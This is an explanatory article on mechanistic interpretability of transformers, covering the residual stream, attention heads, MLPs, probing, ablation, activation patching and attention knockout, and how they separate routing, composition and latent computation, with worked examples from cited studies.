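# Information routing, composition and latent computation in transformers

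## How a transformer moves and changes information

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text and produces a score for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the many calculations between the text and the scores do. Part of that field concerns three mechanisms that are easy to confuse from the outside. In routing, the network carries information from one place to another. In composition, later steps build on the outputs of earlier ones. In latent computation, the network produces an intermediate value and uses it without ever writing it out.

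Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a good model continues with "8". It could copy the figure if the prompt also included an earlier sentence saying that spiders have 8 legs. It could instead combine separate clues that each make "8" more likely, without inferring "spider". The phrase "number of" makes digits more likely, "legs" makes small even numbers more likely, and "webs" may appear near "8" in the training text often enough to make "8" the most likely continuation. Or the model could first infer "spider" and then use "spider" to find the number of legs.

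All three produce the same character. Trying more prompts helps a little to distinguish the three, because a network that only adds up clues should make mistakes on unusual combinations of them, but a direct test requires changing something inside the network. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) describes such a test by Anthropic's researchers. When they replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" on a spider prompt, the model answered 6. Understanding this experiment requires some knowledge of the network's parts.

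### From tokens to scores

Text enters a transformer as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word may be several. Spacing can also change how a word is split. For example, " Ralph" with its leading space may be one token, while "Ralph" without the space is split into "R" and "alph". The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each token. From then on it keeps one vector at each token position, called the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

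The layers then work on these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"), and each part reads the residual stream, calculates an update and adds the update back in. Nothing overwrites the old contents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the result as a running sum:

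h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + (attention_2 + MLP_2) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the embedding and h_L is the stream after layer L. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling that the network applies before each part reads the stream. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the sum has 193 terms.

This way of describing transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the residual stream as a communication channel. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something removes it. An analyst can also split the final vector exactly into the contributions of individual parts, but these contributions are not independent. Layer 20's contribution depends nonlinearly on everything that layers 1 to 19 added, so deleting an early contribution also changes later ones. This dependence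 causes much of the difficulty in interpreting experiments on transformers.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. The result is one number per vocabulary entry. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) / (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

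The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit doesn't change any probability. If the logit of "8" is 2 higher than the logit of "6", then "8" is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as "6".

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 Anthropic paper behind the spider experiment, the stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token in the first layer. By the last layer, one matrix multiplication is enough to read off the prediction. So in the spider prompt, the vector at the final position starts out as roughly "is" and ends up giving "8" the highest score, although the words that make "8" the right answer are all at earlier positions.

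### Attention heads

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the residual stream. One part of a head determines which positions it reads from, and another determines what it copies from them.

For the choosing, the head multiplies the vector at each position by two learned matrices, which gives a query and a key. To decide how much position *t* should read from position *s*, it takes the dot product of the query at *t* and the key at *s*, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides it by the square root of the head's width *d*. Softmax then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

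weight(t, s) = softmax over s of (query_t · key_s / √d)

In a model that generates text, position *t* can read only from itself and from earlier positions.

For the copying, the head multiplies each position's vector by a third matrix to get a value. It averages the values using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at *t*:

update(t) = W_output × (sum over s of weight(t, s) × value_s)

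In the spider prompt, a head at "is" might have a query that closely matches the key at "webs". Almost all of the attention weight then falls on "webs", and the head adds a version of the "webs" vector to the stream at "is". It can pass on only part of that vector because heads are narrow, typically 64 or 128 dimensions according to Elhage and colleagues.

An attention head chooses which tokens to read from and what information to move from them. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" shows how separate these two jobs are with a thought experiment in which a network is run once to record every head's attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In the small networks it studies, which have attention layers but no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from computing the attention weights.

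The separation also causes recognisable errors. In a network with a single layer, a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". How strongly the head reads "keep" depends on the current word ("in" or "at"), but what it then adds depends only on "keep", so no single head can favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at".

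Plain copying was very common in these networks. In one of them, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that reading a token made that same token a more likely output. Somewhat larger models had heads that passed on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings. Whether these heads count as copying depends partly on the definition, and Elhage and colleagues say they have no fully robust one.

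### MLPs

An MLP takes the vector at one position and returns an update for that same position, with no access to any other:

update = W_2 × σ(W_1 × h + b_1) + b_2

The matrix W_1 produces a list of numbers, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and each entry is a neuron. The function σ is simple and nonlinear. A standard choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

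That small nonlinearity lets a neuron respond to a combination of inputs. Suppose the stream at some position contains a number *a*, which is 1 if the previous word was "Nobel" and 0 otherwise, and a number *b*, which is 1 if the current word is "Peace" and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* can do that. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) builds a toy example on this phrase. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. Without the head, the neuron would receive no information about "Nobel".

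Barez and colleagues write that attention "primarily" routes, aggregates and composes information across positions, while MLPs "often" transform features and retrieve facts. Both descriptions are qualified because the division of labor isn't strict. A head's value and output matrices can change the information it carries. A head can also compute by choosing where to read. For example, a head that always reads from the larger of two numbers has compared them. Some heads read mainly from their own position, so they move little information between positions. Elhage and colleagues found signs that a few of these heads, along with some MLP neurons, erase information that earlier layers had written. Knowing that a component is a head or an MLP is therefore not enough to determine its role in a given answer.

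### Probes and ablation

The least invasive way to look for "spider" inside the network is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations (the vectors it computes as it runs). The researcher runs the model on a few hundred prompts, some about spiders and some about other animals, and saves the vector at one chosen layer and position each time. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to predict "spider" or "not spider" from the vector, and tests it on new prompts. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading without changing the model.

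High probe accuracy is evidence that the information is present. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. A very flexible probe, however, can find patterns in noise. The usual check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Even if the probe passes this check, later layers may not use the information it found.

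Ablation goes further by removing part of the computation. A researcher sets the output of one head to zero, lets the rest of the network run, and checks whether the answer is still "8". Zero is not a neutral value, because later layers were trained with that head's output present, and removing it can put them in a state that no real text produces. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, warns that this defect is inherent to zero ablation. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts disturbs the network somewhat less, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled.

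Both versions of ablation remove several kinds of information at once. After reading "The Colosseum is in", a model's activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence concerns a location. If an ablation stops the model from predicting "Rome", the loss of any one of these could be responsible.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a run on a different prompt, so that only the difference between the two prompts changes. The prompt whose run the researcher alters is the base prompt. The one that supplies the replacement is the donor prompt. For the spider question, the donor could be "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", to which the answer is 6. The procedure goes like this:

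1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt as far as the place of interest, for instance the residual stream at "webs" after layer 10.
3. Overwrite that activation with the one saved at the same place in the donor run (here, at "honey").
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual from the altered state.
5. Compare the logits of "8" and "6" with those of the unaltered base run.

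The researcher then repeats this for other layers and positions. Positions are easy to match when the prompts have the same number of tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole residual-stream vectors, then moving to single heads, MLP outputs or neurons once it is clear which layers and positions matter. Path patching is more specific still, because it changes only what one component sends to another.

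The choice of donor determines what such a sweep can find. For "The Colosseum is in", a donor in Italian locates where the model stores the language of the text, while "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. To find the parts that determine which attribute to recall, a researcher can keep the landmark and patch between a prompt that asks for its city and one that asks for its country. The honey donor can show where the network distinguishes an animal that spins webs from one that makes honey. It will miss any component that makes the answer a number of legs, because both prompts need that component in the same state.

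### Measuring the effect

The standard measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of the other. For the honey donor this is logit("6") − logit("8"). Subtracting cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that favours digits in general.

Probabilities are a worse guide. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on where it started. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also recommends the logit difference and says that probability can miss components that push against the correct answer.

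To compare experiments, researchers express the change as a fraction of the gap between the two unaltered runs. This is the recovery score:

R = (patched − base) / (donor − base)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose that the base run gives "6" a logit of 11 and "8" a logit of 14, so that the difference is −3. In the donor run the difference is +5. After the patch, "6" has a logit of 13 and "8" has 10, a difference of +3. Then

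R = (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 0.75

The patch moved the logit difference three quarters of the way from its value for the spider prompt to its value for the bee prompt, and "6" is now the more likely of the two answers. A score of 0 would mean that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 would mean that it fully reproduced the donor's logit difference.

It also helps to check the logits separately. In this example the difference moved by 6, and 4 of those points came from "8" going down. A patch that only damages the network can also lower the logit of whichever answer was on top, which shifts the logit difference towards the donor's answer. Barez and colleagues also note that the score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unusable when the two unaltered runs have almost the same logit difference, because the denominator is then close to zero.

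The researcher also can't tell from a score of 0.75 what form the information was in when it moved. The vector they moved could have held "honey", "bee" or "6", and any of these might have produced the same score.

### Restoring and corrupting

Patching can run in either direction between two prompts, and the direction changes what a result means. One prompt, usually called clean, produces the behaviour researchers want to explain, and the other, usually called corrupted, is altered so that the behaviour disappears.

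Denoising, as it is commonly called, puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test sufficiency, which is whether restoring that one activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test necessity, which is whether the behaviour breaks without the right activation there. A high R means that the clean behaviour returned if the donor was clean, but that it broke if the donor was corrupted, so the score means little unless the reader knows which prompt was the donor.

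Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests do not mirror each other, using an example in which two parts, A and B, feed a third. The third part needs both inputs to be right in an AND arrangement, but only one in an OR arrangement.

| Arrangement | Restore A alone in a corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | No effect, because B is still wrong | Behaviour breaks |
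| OR | Behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still right |

A researcher using only denoising would miss A in the AND case, and one using only noising would miss it in the OR case. Both cases occur in real transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like AND, while backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave like OR.

The "Nobel Peace" toy circuit shows that restoring one component can be sufficient to recover an output even though that component doesn't do all the computation. If random words replace the prompt, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize". Restoring the head's output has no effect, because the word "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's restored activation comes from a run in which the head had already fetched "Nobel" and the neuron had combined it with "Peace". Restoring a late activation therefore also restores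 the results of everything upstream of it. Noising, by contrast, shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary.

Barez and colleagues describe a more demanding test of whether a whole set of components is sufficient for a behaviour. The test corrupts everything outside the set and leaves the set itself unchanged. Researchers rarely find a set that is small, necessary and sufficient, and the sets they do find typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

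## Routing: moving information without changing it

If an earlier sentence in the spider prompt says that spiders have 8 legs, the model can answer by carrying "8" from that sentence to the final position, which is the simplest form of routing. If the earlier sentence said 9, then 9 should arrive instead, and rewording the rest of the prompt shouldn't change that.

Routing moves information from one position or layer to another without changing what it says about the input. To put this more exactly, call the content at the source *c*, and call what arrives at the destination *r*. The network has routed *c* if

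r = g(c)

where *g* is a change of encoding that stays the same from prompt to prompt. What arrives then varies with the source's content and with nothing else. The definition has to allow for re-encoding because an attention head multiplies everything it reads by its value and output matrices, so the "8" that arrives is rarely the same list of numbers as the "8" that left. Turning "France" into "Paris" is more than re-encoding, even though each country has one capital, because the network has to supply a fact that the source vector may not have contained.

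The definition applies to one piece of content at a time. A head might route the number of legs and drop everything else. The definition doesn't specify how strongly the content arrives, which depends on the attention weight. Other words in the prompt can raise or lower that weight.

### Other meanings of the word

Many researchers also use "routing" for choosing which position to read. If the prompt gives the number of legs for spiders, ants and crabs, a head has to pick out the right sentence before it can move any information from it. "Selection" is a clearer name for this step, which the queries and keys perform.

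A third use is choosing a procedure. In *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, Zhang and Ma (2026) trained transformers on small prediction problems. Each prompt contained 32 input-output examples followed by a new input. Which of four methods worked best depended on how the researchers had generated the examples. One method assumes that few input variables matter, one resists outliers, one relies on the nearest examples, and one shrinks all the coefficients slightly. The format of the prompt did not indicate which method was best. Zhang and Ma inferred the model's method by running all four on the same problem and finding the one whose answer was closest to the model's.

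They then replaced the part of the residual stream that encoded the method with the same part from another prompt. In a model with 306 million parameters, this switched the answer to the intended method in 73.8% of cases, compared with 13.2% to 24.5% for control patches. The patched answers kept 96.7% of their original quality, so the patch had not simply broken the model. However, the closest method is only a proxy for what the model computes, and the success rate fell to 51.2% on the quarter of prompts where the two closest methods were hardest to tell apart.

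In this experiment, the model infers a property of the 32 examples and its answer depends on that property, so the property is an intermediate value. The word "route" describes the property's effect on later steps. The experiment doesn't require anything to move between positions.

Mixture-of-experts models have several alternative MLPs in a layer, called experts, and a small "router" that sends each token's vector to one or two of them. The router chooses which weights process the vector, but the vector stays at the same position. The choice of expert also doesn't reliably reveal the procedure used. When Zhang and Ma trained mixture-of-experts models on the same problems, only 72% to 77% of expert assignments agreed with the method that each expert most often handled.

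### Attention knockout

Because information can cross between positions only through attention, researchers can test for routing by blocking attention between two positions. In attention knockout, they set the score between a reading position *t* and a source position *s* to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. They do this for every head in a window of consecutive layers and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The knockout does not change the vector at *s*, and other positions can still read it.

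Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this method to study how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested each model on about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly. Preventing the final position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Preventing it from reading the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the critical information about the subject does, even when the words come in a different order.

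The method has some well-known weaknesses. Blocking one layer may achieve nothing if the information has already crossed in an earlier one, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked windows of five or nine layers. Information can also travel through a third position. And a knockout does more than remove a connection, because softmax weights must still add up to 1. *WISH* (2026), a paper on explaining vision-language models, derives what happens to the positions that remain:

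new weight = old weight / (1 − total blocked weight)

Suppose an attention head gives the subject a weight of 0.9 and the other words a total of 0.1. Knocking out the connection to the subject raises the other words' total to 1, so the head adds ten times as much of their content. The answer might then get worse because the subject is missing or because the head adds more of the other content. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models choose between named options, therefore uses controls that block other connections in the same layers.

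### Recalling a fact

Geva and colleagues combined the knockouts with other tests and arrived at a three-step account of factual recall:

1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of the subject with many related attributes.
2. Attention carries the relation to the final position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that the relation asks for.

The evidence for enrichment comes from multiplying the subject's vector by the unembedding, as if it were the final vector, and looking at the 50 highest-scoring words. In the later layers, close to half of these words were associated with the subject. Cancelling the early MLP updates in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

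To study extraction, the researchers applied the same reading to what each layer added at the final position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's statements, at least one attention layer's update had the eventual answer as its top word. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention extracts the attribute rather than just passing it on "as-is". But the ranks measure how prominent "Apple" is in the encoding the network uses for its output. The subject's vector could hold "Apple" in a different encoding that the head translates, which would still be routing by the definition above.

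Later research has revised parts of this account. In Qwen-based models, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found redundancy in the enrichment step.

The order of the steps can change too. Diffusion language models can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so the subject's position can read a relation that comes after it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that in these models, the first attention layer moves the wording of the relation into the subject's vector. When the subject's tokens in that layer could read only the relation, 84% of the layer's effect remained.

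### Extracting "basketball" from "Michael Jordan"

Suppose the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". If the vector at "Jordan" already encodes basketball, Chicago and much else, a head that delivers only "basketball" to the final position is selecting and routing existing information. If the vector identifies only the person, and the head's matrices turn that identity into a sport, the head is recalling a fact, much as in the example of France and Paris.

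Geva and colleagues found signs that heads recall facts themselves. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the value and output matrices of some head could alone map part of the subject's name to the answer. The calculation is approximate because it uses the name's embedding, whereas in a real run the head reads an enriched vector. The same head could therefore pass on an attribute already in that vector and strengthen it with its own mapping.

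A more direct test would change the sport in Jordan's vector to baseball and leave the identity alone. A head that routes the sport would then deliver "baseball", while one that derives the sport from the identity would still deliver "basketball". The test is difficult because it requires finding the part of the vector that encodes only the sport.

It is also unclear how the question determines which attribute arrives. A single head cannot deliver "basketball" when the question is about Jordan's sport and "Chicago" when it is about his team's city, just as it could not favour "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Either different questions activate different heads, or later steps discard the attributes that are irrelevant to the question. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent evidence that several mechanisms add up to produce the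 recalled fact, which makes it less likely that one head produces it alone.

### Patching queries, keys and values

A knockout can show that a connection matters, but not what information it carries. Key/value patching tests this by replacing the keys and values that one position reads from another with those from a donor run. The source position's residual stream stays unchanged, so the donor's information can enter only through the chosen connection. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used this method on a small arithmetic model and found that only one of three input numbers affected the answer through the connection they tested.

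Patching queries, keys and values separately gives more detail. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. Each image was a strip of panels containing a shape and a letter, and the question had the form "What is the letter inside the star?" The donor run had a different image and asked about a different shape. The researchers arranged each pair so that every kind of information a patch might transfer would lead to a different letter. They then patched small groups of heads at the word that names the shape:

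| Patched part | What the patch transferred | Resulting answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | The shape to look for | The letter in the donor's shape, found in the base image | 81.0% |
| Keys | The layout of the donor image | The letter in the panel where the donor image has the base prompt's shape | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys | The donor's choice of panel | The letter in that panel of the base image | 95.0% |
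| Values | Nothing that changed the answer | The original letter | 95.4% |

The heads at "star" therefore determine which panel to read but don't fetch the letter. The model produces its answer later, at a colon, so the panel's location has to reach that token. Gandikota and colleagues identified 16 "relay heads" that carry it there. When they blocked these heads from reading the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads from the same layers. In another test, they let only the relay heads read the shape word's values from a run with the donor's panel choice and left the rest of the run unaltered. The model then answered with the letter in the donor's panel 89.0% of the time. Together, the tests are strong evidence of routing because they show that the model needs this connection and that the connection alone is enough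 to transfer the location.

Researchers can also patch every earlier position at once by replacing the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of the tokens a transformer has already processed. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged caches between language models and their fine-tuned copies. This tests whether a behaviour comes from the earlier positions, in which case it moves with the cache, or depends on what the model computes as it writes.

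A habit of always answering in German largely transferred to the original model, but skills such as extracting data into a structured format mostly did not. For behaviours such as giving bad medical advice, the result depended heavily on whether the patch included the last token of the prompt. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Heavier fine-tuning seemed to make them less dependent on the cache. Swapping a whole cache also changes both which positions later heads attend to and what information they read there, so on its own it can't distinguish selection from carrying.

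### Carrying a value or a pointer

The relay heads carry a pointer. In computing, a pointer is a stored location that a program follows to find a value. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found pointers in language models that answer questions about short stories. In their lookback mechanism, the model copies one reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the payload, which is information the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model needs the payload. There the pointer forms a query that matches the address's key, and attention brings the payload forward.

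An experiment with Llama-3-70B shows how to tell pointers from values. In the base story, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes is in the cup, and the answer is "coffee", the second drink. The donor story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers patched the residual stream at the final colon, one layer at a time.

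In layers 34 to 52, the patch changed the answer to "beer". That was not the right answer to either story, so the patch can't have moved the donor's answer. It had moved something equivalent to "the first drink", which later heads used to find the drink in the base story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea" because the model had already retrieved the drink itself. An ordinary patching experiment might record both results as a loss of "coffee". Distinguishing them requires two prompts whose answers are in different places.

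Carrying the pointer is routing, but the pointer encodes the order in which the drink appeared, so replacing "beer" with "water" doesn't change it. Information about which drink it was moves only in the later step, when attention follows the pointer.

Models also carry addresses to the positions where they store values. After reading "Anna Oslo", a model can complete a later "Anna" with "Oslo" using an induction circuit. Earlier layers carry "Anna" to the position of "Oslo", where it becomes part of the key. The later "Anna" matches that key, and attention copies "Oslo". In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) disrupted the transfer of "Anna" to "Oslo" in Qwen3.5-4B, a model that combines attention with recurrent layers, which pass a running memory from token to token. Restoring only the original key at "Oslo" in the next attention layer recovered 98.3%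 of the lost logit difference. Restoring the value there recovered much less, which indicates that the transferred information served almost entirely as an address.

Prakash and colleagues distinguish the induction circuit from a lookback. The induction circuit passes information about a token only to the next token, while a lookback also sends a copy to the position where retrieval later happens.

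### When a condition determines the answer

Information may also be the result of a computation before it moves. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave three open models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". To follow the rule, a model has to decide whether the condition is true and then choose the word that goes with it. The experiment uses four prompts to separate the two:

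| Prompt | Rule | Is the number above 5? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | dog if true, cat if false | Yes | dog |
| Donor A | dog if true, cat if false | No | cat |
| Donor B | cat if true, dog if false | Yes | cat |
| Donor C | cat if true, dog if false | No | dog |

Donors B and C are the important ones because they distinguish transfer of the truth value from transfer of the answer word. In the first case, patching from B should leave the answer at "dog" and patching from C should change it to "cat". In the second, the results should be reversed. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patches at the final position transferred the truth value in layers 21 and 22 and the answer word from layer 23. Across six languages, 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language met the criterion that Thavarasa and Sukumar had fixed in advance for isolating the truth value.

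The truth value seems to form at the number's position. Patches there had their greatest effect around layers 14 and 15 and no effect by layer 20. So the model first computes the condition latently and then routes the result to the final position.

With the threshold fixed at 5, moving "true" and moving "7" would have the same effect, so either could explain the result. A donor with the number 4 and a threshold of 3 would distinguish them, because its condition is true but 4 is below the base prompt's threshold of 5. Thavarasa and Sukumar did not run that kind of test, but they recovered 67% of the change in logit difference by patching a direction they had identified with truth.

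They also looked for a reusable "router" that turns the truth value into an answer. They found a direction in the residual stream that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, but it switched between "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the same direction kept working when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, as long as the answers were still "dog" and "cat". The direction was therefore specific to those two words, and testing only those words would have made it look like a general mechanism for choosing.

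### Attention weights and information flow

Attention maps show how much weight each position gives to the others, but they don't fully show where information goes, because a head's update also depends on the values. If a position has a weight of 0.9 and a value close to zero, the head moves almost nothing from it. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that heads must behave this way in some tasks where they should do nothing until a trigger appears. A head's weights must add up to 1 even while it does nothing, so it puts most of the weight on a fixed position such as the start of the text.

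*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) describes a related experiment comparing weights with causal effects in a newer architecture, block attention residuals. This architecture replaces the fixed sum of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted average, so the network has explicit weights for how much it reads from different depths. Javadov tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on looking up values in a short list, removing one source at a time, rescaling the remaining weights and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. A fall of 2.3 makes the answer about ten times less likely.

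| Source | Weight in attention layers | Fall when removed there | Weight in MLPs | Fall when removed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks of layers | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the most weight never had the largest effect. For MLPs, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current block but about five times its effect. The previous block received 8% to 10% of the weight, yet removing it made no detectable difference.

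Javadov also loaded an ordinary model into the same architecture. A fixed formula set this model's routing weights regardless of the prompt, so they can't be used to infer what the model had learned. The study covers only one trained model of the new type, which got 54% of the four-option questions right. Removing a source also rescaled the weights of the remaining sources, so a source whose removal had no measured effect may still carry information that the others can replace.

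These weights connect depths within the network, so the numbers don't apply directly to attention between tokens, but the same reason for caution does. In the image experiments, Gandikota and colleagues found that the heads with the largest causal effect were better at reading the pointer than heads chosen by their attention patterns. An attention map can suggest which connections to test, but only a knockout or a patch can show whether they carry the answer.

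## Composition: how steps build on one another

A pointer is useful only if a later component reads it. Reading a pointer is an example of serial composition, in which one component's output becomes part of another's input. Integration occurs when two or more pieces of information jointly determine a result that is not the sum of their separate effects. Researchers call both "composition", but each can occur without the other.

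Suppose in the spider prompt one head copies "spins" to the position of "webs", and a head in a later layer copies it from there to "is". The second head depends on the first, so this is serial composition. But with the attention weights held fixed, each head only multiplies what it reads by a matrix. If the first head reads a vector made of two parts, *x* + *y*, the final position receives W₂W₁x + W₂W₁y. Each part arrives as it would have without the other, so the heads have not integrated them.

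The opposite case is a neuron in the first MLP of GPT-2 that responds to the word "The" only at the very start of a text. GPT-2 starts each position by adding a token embedding and a position embedding, so both facts are in the stream before any component has run, and neither is computed from the other. The neuron can integrate them by computing ReLU(a + b − 1), as in the "Nobel Peace" example, and so respond only when both are true.

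Attention can also integrate information. The score between two positions is a product of a query and a key, so the effect of changing the query depends on the key.

### A test with two sites

To test for integration, a researcher patches two sites, A and B, first separately and then together:

interaction = base − (A replaced) − (B replaced) + (both replaced)

Each term is an output such as a logit difference. Two cases with the same single-site results show why the fourth run is necessary:

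| Run | Additive case | Case with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 3 |
| A replaced | 2 | 2 |
| B replaced | 1 | 1 |
| Both replaced | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 |

Replacing A alone lowers the result by 1, and replacing B alone lowers it by 2. If the effects add, replacing both lowers it by 3, to 0. In the right-hand column, replacing both lowers it by only 2, so part of A's contribution depended on B being intact. The interaction is positive for an AND arrangement, because losing either input already destroys the result, and negative for an OR arrangement, because the damage appears only when both inputs are gone.

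The test can mislead when A feeds B. If A affects the output only through B, replacing B overwrites whatever A sent, so replacing both gives the same output as replacing B alone. This is the result in the right-hand column, but it would occur even if A and B were two linear copying heads. The sites therefore have to be parallel, such as two heads in the same layer or the embeddings of two different words.

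The measured interaction also depends on which output is used. With only two candidate answers, logit differences of 3, 2, 1 and 0 correspond to probabilities of about 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 for the preferred answer. The same arithmetic on these probabilities gives an interaction of −0.16, which comes entirely from the softmax, since the effects on the logits are exactly additive.

### Queries, keys and values

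A head reads the residual stream separately to form its queries, keys and values, so Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head, *h*₁, can affect a later one, *h*₂. Two matrices summarise each head. W_OV is the output matrix times the value matrix, and it determines what the head writes when it reads a given vector. W_QK combines the query and key matrices, so that the attention score between positions *t* and *s* is x_tᵀ W_QK x_s before dividing by √d.

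| Kind | What *h*₂ does with the output of *h*₁ | What changes | Composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query composition | Uses it to form the query at the reading position | Where *h*₂ reads | ‖W_QK(h₂)ᵀ W_OV(h₁)‖ / (‖W_QK(h₂)‖ ‖W_OV(h₁)‖) |
| Key composition | Uses it to form the key at a source position | Where *h*₂ reads | ‖W_QK(h₂) W_OV(h₁)‖ / (‖W_QK(h₂)‖ ‖W_OV(h₁)‖) |
| Value composition | Copies it onwards from a source position | What *h*₂ moves | ‖W_OV(h₂) W_OV(h₁)‖ / (‖W_OV(h₂)‖ ‖W_OV(h₁)‖) |

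The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score measures how much the directions *h*₁ writes to overlap with those *h*₂ reads from. In a stream with two dimensions, if *h*₁ writes only to the first and *h*₂ reads only from the second, the product of their matrices is zero, so the score is too. If both use only the first dimension, the score is 1. Elhage and colleagues also subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape, since some overlap occurs by chance. In the two-layer model they studied, most pairs of heads scored well below that average.

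Value composition has a special property. If *h*₁ reads position *r* and writes to *s*, and *h*₂ reads *s* and writes to *t*, then the part of the result that passes through both heads is

sum over r of (A₂A₁)(t, r) × W_OV(h₂) W_OV(h₁) x_r

where A₁ and A₂ are the two tables of attention weights. This has the same form as the output of one head, with attention pattern A₂A₁ and value-output matrix W_OV(h₂)W_OV(h₁). Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Two heads that each read the previous token, for instance, make a virtual head that reads the token two places back. Because two movements in a row are still a movement, value composition can extend a route without adding any integration. Query and key composition can't be reduced in this way, because they change the attention weights themselves.

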